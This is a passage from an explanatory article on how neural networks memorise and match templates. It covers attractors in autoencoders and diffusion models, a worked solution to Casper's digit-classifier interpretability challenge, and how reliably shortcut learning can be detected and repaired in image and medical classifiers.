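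Ordinary networks can similarly drift towards a constant answer when the input is unfamiliar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* attributes this to signals that shrink from layer to layer, because unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the directions to which the weights respond. The biases then dominate the output and together produce something close to the best answer possible without using the input. The effect appeared across eight datasets, though not for inputs designed to fool the network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) calls this more dangerous in some respects than extreme outputs, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion.

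### What a test on new digits misses

Training on a single image is artificial, so Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to copy all 60,000 MNIST training digits. They compared a 20-layer convolutional network, a 10-layer fully connected network and a single fully connected layer. All three copied new digits and blends of two digits well. Only the convolutional network made reasonable copies of images that weren't digits.

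All three would have passed a benchmark made of new digits. For the single layer, the reason is the same as in Theorem 1. Even 60,000 digits leave some directions in the space of images unused, for example because no digit has ink in the far corners. Training never corrects the layer's response in those directions, and new digits don't test it, but clothing and artificial patterns do.

The 20-layer convolutional network returned the same 7 for every input when it was trained on a single image of a 7. When it was trained on 60,000 images, it learned to copy its input. A constant output can't fit the training data once the targets differ. Depth therefore makes a network more likely to store a picture, but doesn't make this inevitable.

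Training on two images is enough to prevent a network from returning the same image for every input, but it doesn't teach the network to copy new inputs. Deep networks trained on two digits reproduced both perfectly, but returned a mixture of them for new inputs, sometimes closer to one or the other depending on the input. Networks trained on three digits gave similar results. Pictures reconstructed from brain scans can also contain mixtures of training images, which are harder to recognise there.

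### Autoencoders as associative memory

When a network stores more images, its templates can be harder to detect because its outputs look like good copies of its inputs. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) revealed the templates by repeatedly feeding each output back in as the next input. They used autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. One learned to reproduce 500 small photographs almost perfectly. When they started from a damaged version of a photograph, the output usually settled on the original, but sometimes on a different training photograph with similar content.

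A stored image of this kind is an attractor, so inputs close enough to it move towards it with every pass. Whether an image is an attractor depends on the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which changes in particular directions grow or shrink in one pass. If all the eigenvalues are below 1 in size, every small deviation from the image eventually shrinks to zero.

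Repeated passes therefore make a weak pull visible. If one pass preserves 90 per cent of a detail, the output looks like a faithful copy, but after 50 passes only about half a per cent of the detail remains. With an autoencoder trained on 2,000 MNIST digits, a single pass could appear to return a new digit unchanged, but repeated passes ended at a training digit. The researchers also tested the network trained on 500 photographs, starting from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of noise, and found no end point other than a training image.

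Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that a network can reproduce a training image exactly without pulling nearby inputs towards it, so attractors come from the solutions that training tends to find, not from a perfect fit alone. They also proved that training a fully connected network on one example can make that example an attractor if the starting weights are suitably chosen. In their worked case the largest eigenvalue is 0.263, so five passes reduce a small deviation to about 0.1 per cent of its original size. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) extended the theory to several examples in extremely wide networks, under certain conditions.

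Depth also affects how many images a network stores as attractors. With 512 neurons per layer, a network stored none of 100 MNIST digits at depth 1, 49 at depth 16 and 99 at depth 31.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues object to treating the identity map as the goal of learning. It copies any test image perfectly, but nobody needs to train a network to do that. They suggest judging an autoencoder by whether it restores damaged training images, a test that their networks often pass and the identity map always fails. The objection is fair for a system whose inputs are all damaged versions of known pictures. For any other input, the same tendency to output training images replaces the input's content with something from the training set.

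### How the images sit in the weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, showed what such storage can look like. They studied an autoencoder with one hidden layer, trained to remove noise. If it has at least as many hidden neurons as training images, and the images are different enough from one another, one solution that training can reach (a local minimum of the loss) uses the images themselves as weights. With a negligible penalty on large weights, its output is

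f(x) = Σᵢ [xᵢ·x]₊ xᵢ / (‖xᵢ‖² + σ²)

where the xᵢ are the training images, σ is the typical size of the noise in each pixel, and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. Each hidden neuron measures how well the input matches one stored image, and the network then adds that image to the output in proportion to the match. With a single image and no noise, this is the Π∥ term of Theorem 1 for any input with a positive match.

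The proof shows only that such a solution exists, alongside many others. In an experiment, however, training found it. After the network learned from five photographs of faces, its weights contained recognisable copies of them. With 10,000 faces, the weights contained patterns common to many faces instead of copies of individual faces.

Diffusion models can go through a stage between storing images and learning what they have in common, and this stage resembles the mixtures of two digits. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained diffusion models on sets of increasing size and compared each generated image with the training images and with other generated images. Models trained on small sets copied training images, while those trained on large sets generated images unlike any training image or other output. Near the transition, some models repeatedly generated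 nearly the same image although nothing like it was in the training set. Pham calls these images spurious patterns, and they are also attractors. A search for copied training images would miss them because they resemble other outputs, not training images. Wider networks needed more data to get past the copying stage. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiments, describes counting these outcomes this carefully as intractable for a large image generator such as Stable Diffusion.

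Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, nevertheless identified training images that act as attractors in version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. One was a furnished room that online shops had repeatedly used as a backdrop for different artworks. The model had stored the room's layout, which stayed fixed while the art on the wall varied, just as in the shops' pictures.

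A small internal code, like a shortage of data, can cause a network to store training images. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, trained 30 convolutional autoencoders with internal codes of 2 to 512 numbers. With codes of 2 to 16 numbers, the attractors tended to resemble training images closely, and the networks reproduced new images less accurately. A code that small can't carry much detail about the input, so the remaining detail has to come from the network itself.

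Fumero and colleagues also computed 4,096 attractors without using any images, by starting from pure noise in the autoencoder that forms part of Stable Diffusion. These attractors gave more accurate reconstructions of pictures from six datasets, including satellite and medical images, than random building blocks did. The method can therefore recover some of what a network has learned using only its weights, but building blocks that work well for many kinds of picture are not evidence that the network has stored any particular picture.

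## A digit classifier taken apart neuron by neuron

In February 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT trained a small image network on a secret yes/no rule and challenged other researchers to recover the rule from the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that the network compared every input with one picture, a handwritten 1. Casper confirmed their answer, so the network is a template detector with a known template.

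### The challenge

Casper's rule gave about half of the MNIST digits the label 1 and the rest the label 0. Contestants received the trained network and the digit images, but not the labels. Casper also told them that the network was right on 95.58 per cent of the test images and that one sentence could describe the rule. They also received a picture of a handwritten 1 as a hint.

To win, a contestant had to name the rule and explain how the network carried it out. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide it into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, complains that much of the field's progress came from models and tasks researchers had picked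 themselves. Contestants in this challenge couldn't pick an easy rule because the rule was secret.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed about 24 working hours to find the solution, plus a few days for further tests. Heimersheim posted it under the name StefanHex in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023). The network has two convolutional layers, then a fully connected layer of 200 neurons, then two output neurons, one for each label.

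### Working backwards from the output

The network chooses the label with the larger output. If a is the list of the 200 activations (the numbers that the 200 neurons pass on), the difference between the two outputs is

z₁ − z₀ = (w₁ − w₀)·a + (b₁ − b₀)

where w₁ and w₀ are the weights of the two output neurons, and b₁ and b₀ are their biases. The list w₁ − w₀ contains one number for each of the 200 neurons, which shows how strongly that neuron pushes the answer towards label 1 or label 0.

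Heimersheim and Hobbhahn multiplied each of these numbers by the neuron's typical activation. Every neuron that mattered pushed towards label 1. You would normally expect some neurons to favour each label, so this suggested that label 0 was the default when no neuron responded strongly.

Next they looked at how the 200 activations vary from image to image. Each image gives a point in a 200-dimensional space, which can't be plotted directly, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points spreads out most. They kept the top two, which preserved about 90 per cent of the variation. Plotted along these two directions, the images formed a V, with label 0 at the corner and label 1 along the two arms, so the network had two separate ways of reaching label 1.

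To find out what the arms represented, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used feature visualisation, which generates images that excite a chosen neuron or direction as much as possible. It had given no clear result for whole directions in the space, but when they applied it to each of the 200 neurons, two kinds of image stood out: a 1, and a 1 with light and dark reversed. The neurons with these images were also the ones that contributed most to the two arms.

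They then put the hint image through the network, and it landed further out on one arm than any other digit. The furthest digit on the other arm was a handwritten 0, which didn't help them. Eventually they tried the hint image with light and dark reversed, and it lay exactly in the direction of the other arm.

### The recovered rule

After some trial and error, they settled on a score that takes one line to compute:

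s = x·(h − 0.5)

Here x is the input, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and h is the hint image, with values from 0 to 1. An image gets label 0 if s lies in the band between −17,305 and −7,762, and label 1 otherwise. Of the training digits, about 17,000 lie above the band, 29,000 inside it and 14,000 below it. The rule gives the same label as the network for 96.2 per cent of images, while always answering 1 would match about half.

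The thresholds are easier to understand if we treat every pixel as either black or white. A white pixel on the stroke of the hint's 1 adds 127.5 to the score, and one anywhere else subtracts 127.5. An image gets label 0 if it has between 61 and 135 more white pixels off the stroke than on it. The total brightness of an average MNIST digit equals that of about 102 white pixels, which puts many ordinary digits in this range.

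This probably also explains the handwritten 0. Under this rule, an image resembles the reversed 1 mostly by having a lot of white outside the area where the 1 would be. A boldly drawn 0 has a lot of white, and little of it is in the middle of the image, where the 1 would be.

In a 3 by 3 example of the rule, h is a white vertical bar in the middle column, each pixel is 0 or 1, and scores between −2.25 and −0.25 get label 0.

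| Input (rows from top to bottom) | Score s | Pixels that differ from h | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar: 010, 010, 010 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bar without its top pixel: 000, 010, 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All black: 000, 000, 000 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Horizontal bar: 000, 111, 000 | −0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Left column: 100, 100, 100 | −1.5 | 6 | 0 |
| All white: 111, 111, 111 | −1.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Reversed bar: 101, 101, 101 | −3 | 9 | 1 |

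Because the score is a weighted sum, very different inputs can have the same score, and the rule must then give them the same label. The left column and the all-white square are one such pair, and a 3 and an 8 could be another in the full-sized rule.

The third column of the table gives Casper's own version of the rule. It used the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of two images. Digits at a small or large L1 distance from the hint got label 1, and those at a medium distance got label 0. This looks different from a weighted sum, but the two agree when the template is black and white. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the difference |x − h| is x wherever h is 0, and 1 − x wherever h is 1. Adding these up gives

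L1 distance = H − 2s

where H is the number of white pixels in the template. In the table, H is 3. The real hint image has some grey pixels along the edge of its stroke, so there the match is close but not exact.

The example also shows why the plot had the shape of a V. A single neuron that computes s can't carry out the rule, because its output rises steadily with s, while the label goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. Two neurons can do it:

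p = max(0, s + 0.25)

q = max(0, −s − 2.25)

The network gives label 1 if p + q is above zero. No image can make both p and q positive. If we plot p against q, all images with label 0 are at the origin, and those with label 1 are on the positive part of either axis.

In the real network, groups of neurons act as p and q. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn counted 48 neurons that detect the 1, 31 that detect the reversed 1, and 121 that do nothing useful.

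### Switching the detectors off

So far, the evidence showed only that certain neurons were active when the network gave label 1. To show that these neurons caused the label, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had to disable them, a step called ablation.

They first set the detectors to zero, the most obvious way to switch off a neuron. But when they did this to the group that detects the reversed 1, the network labeled almost every image 1, as if the detectors had been switched on. This happened because these neurons' output was below zero when an image didn't resemble the reversed 1, and the rest of the network had adapted to that.

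As a made-up example, suppose the network gives label 1 when the two groups' contributions add up to more than −1, and the reversed-1 group contributes −2 when it finds no match. An image that matches neither template has a total of 0 − 2 = −2 and correctly gets label 0. Setting the reversed-1 group to zero raises the total to 0, and the label flips to 1.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore set each detector to the lowest value it took on any image in the dataset, which is its true resting value. In the example, the contribution stays at −2 and the label stays 0. With this change the results matched their account:

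- On images closer to the 1, disabling the 48 detectors of the 1 reduced the network to chance, about 50 per cent. Disabling the 31 detectors of the reversed 1 made hardly any difference.
- On images closer to the reversed 1, the results were the other way round.
- Disabling both groups ruined performance on all images.

Chance accuracy is expected here because the network can only output label 0 when its detectors are off, and roughly half the images in each set have that label.

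The failed attempt is relevant to other networks because researchers often set neurons to zero to find out what they do, including in larger classifiers suspected of using a shortcut. Without the plot of resting values, someone could have concluded from the many predictions of 1 that the reversed-1 detectors normally suppress label 1, when they do the opposite.

### Swapping activations between images

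Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes another drawback of setting a neuron to a fixed value. Researchers who call a neuron unimportant usually mean that it carries no information the task needs. But fixing its value tests whether the network still works after a change that may put it in a state it never reaches on real images. Replacing each neuron's output with its average has the same problem. In Casper's network, the average of points on both arms of a V lies between the arms, where there are no images.

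Redwood Research recommends resample ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another input. The new value is one the neuron really produces, but it doesn't depend on the current image. Causal scrubbing uses this method to test a complete explanation. The researcher specifies which inputs should be interchangeable for each part of the network if the explanation is right, then makes all the permitted swaps at once. If the explanation is correct, the network's behaviour shouldn't change.

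Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's explanation permitted these swaps:

1. The 121 useless neurons could each take their activation from any image.
2. If the input's score was too low to set off the detectors of the 1, those detectors could take their activations from any other image that was also too low.
3. If the score was high enough to set them off, the activations had to come from an image with nearly the same score.
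4. The detectors of the reversed 1 followed the same rules at the other end of the scale.

After these swaps, every neuron in the layer was responding to a different picture, often of a different digit, yet the network still gave its original label for 93 to 94 per cent of images. Agreement fell below 93 per cent only when the swapped images' scores could differ by more than 1 per cent. Random labels in the same proportions would agree with the network about half the time, so the explanation accounts for roughly 87 per cent of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

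### The unexplained 6 per cent

The swaps changed the label of about 6 per cent of images, so the explanation doesn't fit all of the network's behaviour. Most of this gap existed before the swaps, since the recovered rule disagrees with the network on 3.8 per cent of images. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn attribute that disagreement to the network's own mistakes, which is plausible because the network also breaks Casper's rule on 4.4 per cent of test images. The swaps account for the other two or three percentage points, which suggests that neurons within a group aren't quite as interchangeable as the explanation assumes.

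Calling these cases mistakes doesn't explain them. The network may be imprecise near the two thresholds, or it may respond to some other feature in those images. Not knowing which hardly matters for a toy classifier, but in a medical classifier, a gap of this size could hide a shortcut that affects 3 per cent of patients.

It is also hard to say what counts as a good result. Redwood Research tested its own explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced, and recovered between 72 and 88 per cent of performance, depending on how specific the explanation was. A simple explanation of how a small language model continues repeated phrases recovered only 35 per cent, and an improved one 86 per cent. These percentages are calculated from loss rather than labels, so they aren't directly comparable with the 93 to 94 per cent. One of the researchers later admitted to being "pretty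 confused" about how to interpret such numbers, and wrote that the results had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. In MNIST, the score s partly tracks the total amount of white in the image, so a wrong explanation based on total white alone might have done fairly well. The hint image helps rule this out, because if the network measured only the amount of white, the thinnest digit should have been furthest out on that arm, not the hint. A more direct test would be to draw two shapes with the same amount of white, one on the stroke of the 1 and one beside it, and see whether the network responds to them differently.

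### A template that was meant to be there

Casper intended the network in this challenge to compare images with a template, so it wasn't taking a shortcut when it learned to do that. We therefore can't use this case to estimate how often ordinary classifiers become template detectors. But because the right answer is known, we can use the network to test whether a method of inspecting networks finds a template when there is one.

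By that standard, the methods did well. Casper called the solution thorough and a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, and reported that several other people who tried the challenges had got stuck. But the hint made the test easier than it should have been. One person found the rule by trying inputs on the network, without looking inside it, and Casper regretted giving the hint. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had already seen the shape of a 1 in their visualisations, so they might have guessed the kind of template without the hint. Getting the exact template would have been harder, since the visualisations showed the 1 only roughly.

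### When the network learns something else

Casper's second challenge had a different outcome. The network was a small transformer, the design behind most language models, and took pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 as input. The secret rule combined several formulas with squares, square roots and remainders. Plotted on a grid of all possible pairs, it produced areas with curved edges and irregular stripes.

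Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained most of what this network did but couldn't recover the formulas. They argued that nobody could, because the network had never learned them. It had memorised the shapes on the grid and filled in the points it hadn't seen from their neighbours. It still labelled 98.6 per cent of all pairs correctly. Under causal scrubbing, the explanation scored 94 per cent, about the same as in the digit challenge. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk".

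*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* argues that the network did more than memorise and has a coherent method, learning for each row of the grid which colours appear in which order and roughly where they change. Four neurons, chosen from 1,024 for the purpose, matched 98.7 per cent of the network's answers. The post's author had not tested this account independently. Even if it is right, the network would have learned a list of colour changes for each row, not Casper's formula.

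The network scored better than the digit classifier, so its accuracy gave no sign that it had learned something other than the intended rule. Inspecting the network did reveal this, which is encouraging for anyone looking for shortcuts. However, inspection can't reveal the intended rule if only the designer knows it.

### How far the method has scaled

Casper described both challenges as "completely toy" and promised harder ones. The next competition planted hidden triggers in a full-sized image classifier, and entrants had to produce pictures that would help people identify the triggers. With the best existing method, people picked the right trigger from eight options 49 per cent of the time. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, one of the four successful entries had set a new record by the time the competition closed in March 2024. Small puzzles have also continued, with Bau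 Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offering a new toy network to take apart nearly every month.

An ordinary digit classifier, which has to tell all ten digits apart, is much harder to explain than Casper's. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) stated that, as far as its researchers knew, nobody had a mechanistic account of how such a network works once it has a hidden layer. They had searched networks of 16 to 64 neurons per layer for combinations of neurons with a clear meaning. Many combinations corresponded to one particular way of drawing a digit, with several for each digit, which suggests that these networks also match templates. But to describe the activations accurately, the researchers needed either almost as many combinations as there were images or many combinations at once for each image. They couldn't rule out that they had only found clusters of similar digits.

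Sorting neurons into groups rarely works in larger networks, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split a language model's 67 million weights into simple pieces, so that only a few are needed for any one input. To check this, they removed the supposedly unneeded pieces in whatever combination did the most damage, a harsher test than random swaps. They traced a few behaviours in detail, such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her", and edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao and Pruinelli (2026) applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights.

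Researchers have also begun to read large image models this way. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) extracts links between visual concepts from the weights of vision transformers. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does something similar for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Its method needs no images, which helps when looking for templates because the analysis doesn't depend on having the right test picture.

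Language models can now do some of this reading. In 2026, MIT researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as plain text. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Astra correctly named the game each of four networks had learned to play, without tools or a list of games to choose from. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a network of 20,486 weights that Astra wrote in a single reply. It scored 517 at a version of the video game Breakout, while a network of the same design, trained in the usual way, scored 25.

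Image classifiers have proved harder to read. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small classifiers, again without tools. Claude got many local details right, such as that one network had stopped training after about three steps. But it tended to connect the networks with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, even when they had learned to recognise fast food or satellite images. In one network trained on satellite images, it labelled an output "frog" when a feature that favoured that output responded most strongly to trees.

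Ahmed also reordered the outputs of a network that really had been trained on CIFAR-10. Claude still identified which outputs were vehicles, but it named the classes in the usual order and got every pair it interpreted wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights so that the network did no better than chance, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45 per cent confidence. Most of these results come from single runs with one model, and Ahmed doesn't claim that they refute the findings for Astra. A model with tools might also do better. In the tests for *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models could write their own analysis programs and run each network up to 50 times, which would let them check a guess like "frog" against the network's behaviour.

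## Classifiers with a planted shortcut

Stephen Casper chose the rule for his digit network, so he could check any explanation of the network against that rule. Explanations of networks trained on real photographs or X-rays can't be checked this way, because nobody knows which rule those networks have learned. Researchers get around this by planting a shortcut. They add a cue that reveals the label, such as a white square whose position depends on the class, and train a network on the altered images. The real features are still present, so the network can learn the cue, the features or both. A network that learns only the cue is a template detector, because changing anything outside the square doesn't affect its answer.

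### Measuring reliance on the cue

The simplest measure compares accuracy on test images with and without the cue. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, call the drop the accuracy difference. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, instead add the cue to images that the network hasn't assigned to the marked class and count how many switch to that class. They treat a network as reliant on the cue if more than 85 per cent switch, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent do for every cue and class.

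The two measures can disagree. Suppose a network recognises every digit when there is no white square, but answers according to the square's position whenever there is one. It is right every time with correctly placed squares and every time without squares, so the accuracy difference is zero. Yet a square in the wrong place would change its answer. Testing whether the cue overrides the rest of the image requires adding a misleading cue, because removing the cue only shows whether the network can do without it.

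### A white patch that marks the class

Suhail and Sethi added a 4 by 4 pixel white patch to images from four standard datasets, at a different position for each class. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The patch covers about 2 per cent of an MNIST image (16 of 784 pixels). They then trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and learn how strongly each tile should influence the others.

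All three types were almost perfect on new images with the patch, so an in-distribution test would have missed the problem, but they were much worse on images without it. The accuracy difference was smallest for the convolutional networks and largest for the transformers. It grew when training took larger steps or went on for longer.

The patch looks the same in every class, and only its position indicates the class. A convolutional filter responds to the patch in the same way almost anywhere in the image, whereas a vision transformer normally receives a code for the position of each tile. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) suggest that these codes make the patch easy to learn. They report in the results section that transformers without the codes came much closer to convolutional networks, but they write in the abstract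 that these transformers were especially likely to ignore the real features. Their explanation is plausible, but this contradiction leaves it unsettled.

Other cues don't produce the same ranking. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures where the background matched the bird 95 per cent of the time. The gap between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group was 37 percentage points for the convolutional network ResNet18, whose worst group was waterbirds on land, and 22 for the transformer ViT-B/16. On skin photographs with a coloured patch as the cue, the gap was 47 points for ResNet18 and 67 for ViT-B/16. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, also used birds, with a background that matched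 98 per cent of the time, and there the transformer did worse than a convolutional network. The type of network alone is therefore a poor guide to how easily a cue will mislead it.

The bird pictures also show that a network can learn a cue and the real features together. When Le and colleagues removed every exception from the training data, ResNet18 still correctly labelled 34 per cent of landbirds on water and 22 per cent of waterbirds on land. Both figures are worse than guessing, but a network that used only the background would have got all of them wrong.

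### Recovering training images from the weights

The accuracy difference reveals a cue only if someone thinks to remove that cue. Suhail and Sethi also tried to see what the classifiers had stored by training a second network, a generator, to produce images that the classifier would assign to a chosen class. Extra loss terms kept the images varied and smooth, and rewarded images that kept their label after small changes.

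The images generated from transformers consisted almost entirely of marks like the planted patch. Those from convolutional networks kept some features of the real pictures, and those from fully connected networks were in between, which agrees with the accuracy differences. The generated images aren't exact copies of training images, because the generator searches for images that produce the desired classifier output, and the extra terms also affect how they look. Two studies cited by Suhail and Sethi came closer to recovering the training data. In 2022, Haim and colleagues reconstructed a significant part of it from the weights of a two-class network, and in 2023, Buzaglo and colleagues got better images from networks with more classes.

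Generating images this way could help find cues that nobody suspects, because a white square that kept appearing in the same place would attract attention. But Suhail and Sethi knew what to look for, and they didn't test whether someone else would recognise the cue.

### When two patterns compete

A white patch is very easy to learn. To vary the difficulty, *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images* (Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues, 2024) uses images made with cellular automata. A cellular automaton starts with a row of random cells and computes each new row from the one above by a fixed rule, and the stacked rows form an image. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The networks had to distinguish these images from copies with shuffled pixels, which contain the same amount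 of black and white but no pattern.

The researchers measured the difficulty of a rule as

S = (1 + k) ln n

where n is the number of values a cell can take and k is the number of neighbours that affect it. The simplest kind has S = 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. Three well-known convolutional networks learned such rules easily and began to fail as S approached 10.

Lei and colleagues put two patterns side by side in each image, usually one easier than the other, and either was enough to classify the image. Performance depended mostly on the easier pattern, wherever it was and even when it filled only a fifth of the image. In a separate experiment, they shuffled everything outside a central square. The networks still recognised a simple pattern until the square had almost vanished.

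They conclude that training inevitably favors the simplest pattern that predicts the label well. Their evidence is less direct than a test with the cue removed. If the easy pattern alone gives near-perfect accuracy, a network that learned both patterns would score the same as one that learned only the easy one. Their conclusion also doesn't explain why, when the two patterns were about equally difficult, the networks did worse than they would have with the easier one alone.

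### How far to trust an attribution map

An attribution map marks the parts of the input image that a method credits for the network's answer. *RoentMod* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in chest X-rays, explains that many methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover parts of the image and record how the output changes.

Lei and colleagues tested such methods on images in which they knew where the information was. They divided each automaton image into quarters, left one intact, and shuffled the rows of another, the columns of a third, and both in the last. A good map should score the intact quarter highest and the fully shuffled one lowest.

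When the intact quarter was always at the top left, all but one of the main methods passed for the VGG19 network, but only two passed for retrained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet18, so a method that works for one network may produce misleading maps for another. The maps became less reliable when the quarters changed places from image to image, and three methods that alter parts of the image failed altogether.

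The fixed arrangement may also have made the maps look more accurate than they were. Lei and colleagues found that VGG19, after its original training on ordinary photographs, favoured features in the top left corner, where the intact quarter was. But a map that assigns no importance to a partly shuffled quarter isn't necessarily wrong, since the network may have ignored that quarter. The researchers consider this more likely than a fault in the maps.

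### Removing the neurons that respond to the cue

If certain neurons encode the cue, removing them might make the network rely on the real features. Le and colleagues tried this with photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 47 per cent of the benign lesions had a coloured calibration patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did. This correlation was accidental, but for the test the researchers deliberately inserted patches into photographs of malignant lesions.

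ResNet18 recognised 57 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch and 37 per cent of those with one. Judging by its results for each group, its accuracy would have been about 91 per cent on a test without the inserted patches.

For each neuron just before the output layer, Le and colleagues made an attribution map and measured what share of the marked area fell on the patch. They call this share the s-score. They then compared three repairs:

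| Repair to ResNet18 | Accuracy on the worst group | Average s-score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.40 |
| Cut off neurons with an s-score above 0.7 | 40% | not given |
| Refit the output weights on data balanced for the patch | 71% | 0.39 |
| Prune connections throughout the network (PruSC) | 73% | 0.18 |

Cutting off the obvious patch neurons achieved little, because many other neurons responded to the patch in some photographs and to the lesion in others. Refitting the output weights worked much better, but it only changed how the network combined its neurons. Those still in use focused on the patch as much as before, and average accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent.

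In another experiment, the researchers pruned the network using training data without any patches. The pruned network treated lesions almost the same with or without a patch, but it recognised only about half of the malignant ones. For malignant lesions without a patch, this was worse than before pruning, so the removed connections must also have helped to recognise cancer.

The transformer had no clear set of patch neurons. Its average s-score was only 0.23, even though the patch misled it more than it misled ResNet18. Some of its attention heads, the parts that determine how tiles influence one another, linked the lesion to the patch. Refitting the output weights still raised its accuracy on the worst group from 16 to 76 per cent.

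Finding the patch neurons required an outline of the patch in the training images, and refitting the weights required data balanced for the patch. A developer who hadn't noticed the patch could not have made either repair. The s-score also depends on attribution maps, so faults in those maps affect the score.

### Better-looking maps without better behaviour

A developer who knows which part of the image matters can train a network to produce attribution maps that mark that part. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this training changes how the network classifies images. They pasted clothes from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image.

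Training that acted directly on the maps increased the share of their weight on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points, on average. But when the researchers assigned the cue at random, this training raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Adding training images that showed only the clothes raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but had a smaller effect on the maps. It worked better against the square and the background, which can be cut away, than against the tint, which also covers the clothes. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its score on the same random-cue test.

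They also showed each network the clothes alone and the cue alone to test directly what it could use. With a strong background cue, the clothes-only training images made the network rely more on the clothes, but all six types of attribution map became less accurate at showing what affected its answers. A developer therefore can't conclude from a more sensible-looking map that the network has stopped using a shortcut.

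### Shortcuts that affect only some images

A single attribution map for a whole dataset can hide cues that matter in only some images. Achara and colleagues trained two comparison networks alongside the one they were examining. One learned the same task from data balanced for a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and the other learned to recognise the attribute. The researchers then looked for regions where the examined network's map resembled the attribute network's map in ways that the balanced network couldn't account for, and sorted the resulting patterns into eight recurring groups.

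One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In the training data, the label matched the patient's sex 90 per cent of the time. The shortcut regions lay mostly around the breast shadow or in lower areas outside the lungs. Ranking new images by the error rates of their groups also helped to find mistakes, as the top 20 per cent of images contained much more than 20 per cent of the errors.

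The evidence that these regions cause the errors is mixed. For a convolutional network on the chest X-rays, covering each group's shortcut regions narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups of patients by 5.9 points, but covering random regions narrowed it by 5.7. Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network while strengthening the task regions had a larger effect on the transformer, narrowing its 36.9-point gap by 12.8 points. The method also can't be used to find which attribute to examine, so the attribute must be chosen beforehand.

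### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Medical images can contain cues that nobody planted. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) mentions networks that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, although drains treat the condition. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily this happens by training ResNet18 networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoid refried beans or beer. The networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

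AUC stands for "area under the curve". For beer, it is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient who avoids beer higher than a randomly chosen patient who drinks it. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three abstainers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two drinkers score 0.7 and 0.3. The abstainer scores higher in four of the six pairs of an abstainer and a drinker, so the AUC is 0.67.

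AUC differs from accuracy, although ZME Science reports the results as 63 and 73 per cent accuracy. If 90 per cent of patients drank beer, a network that gave everyone the same score and always answered "drinks beer" would be 90 per cent accurate but have an AUC of only 0.5.

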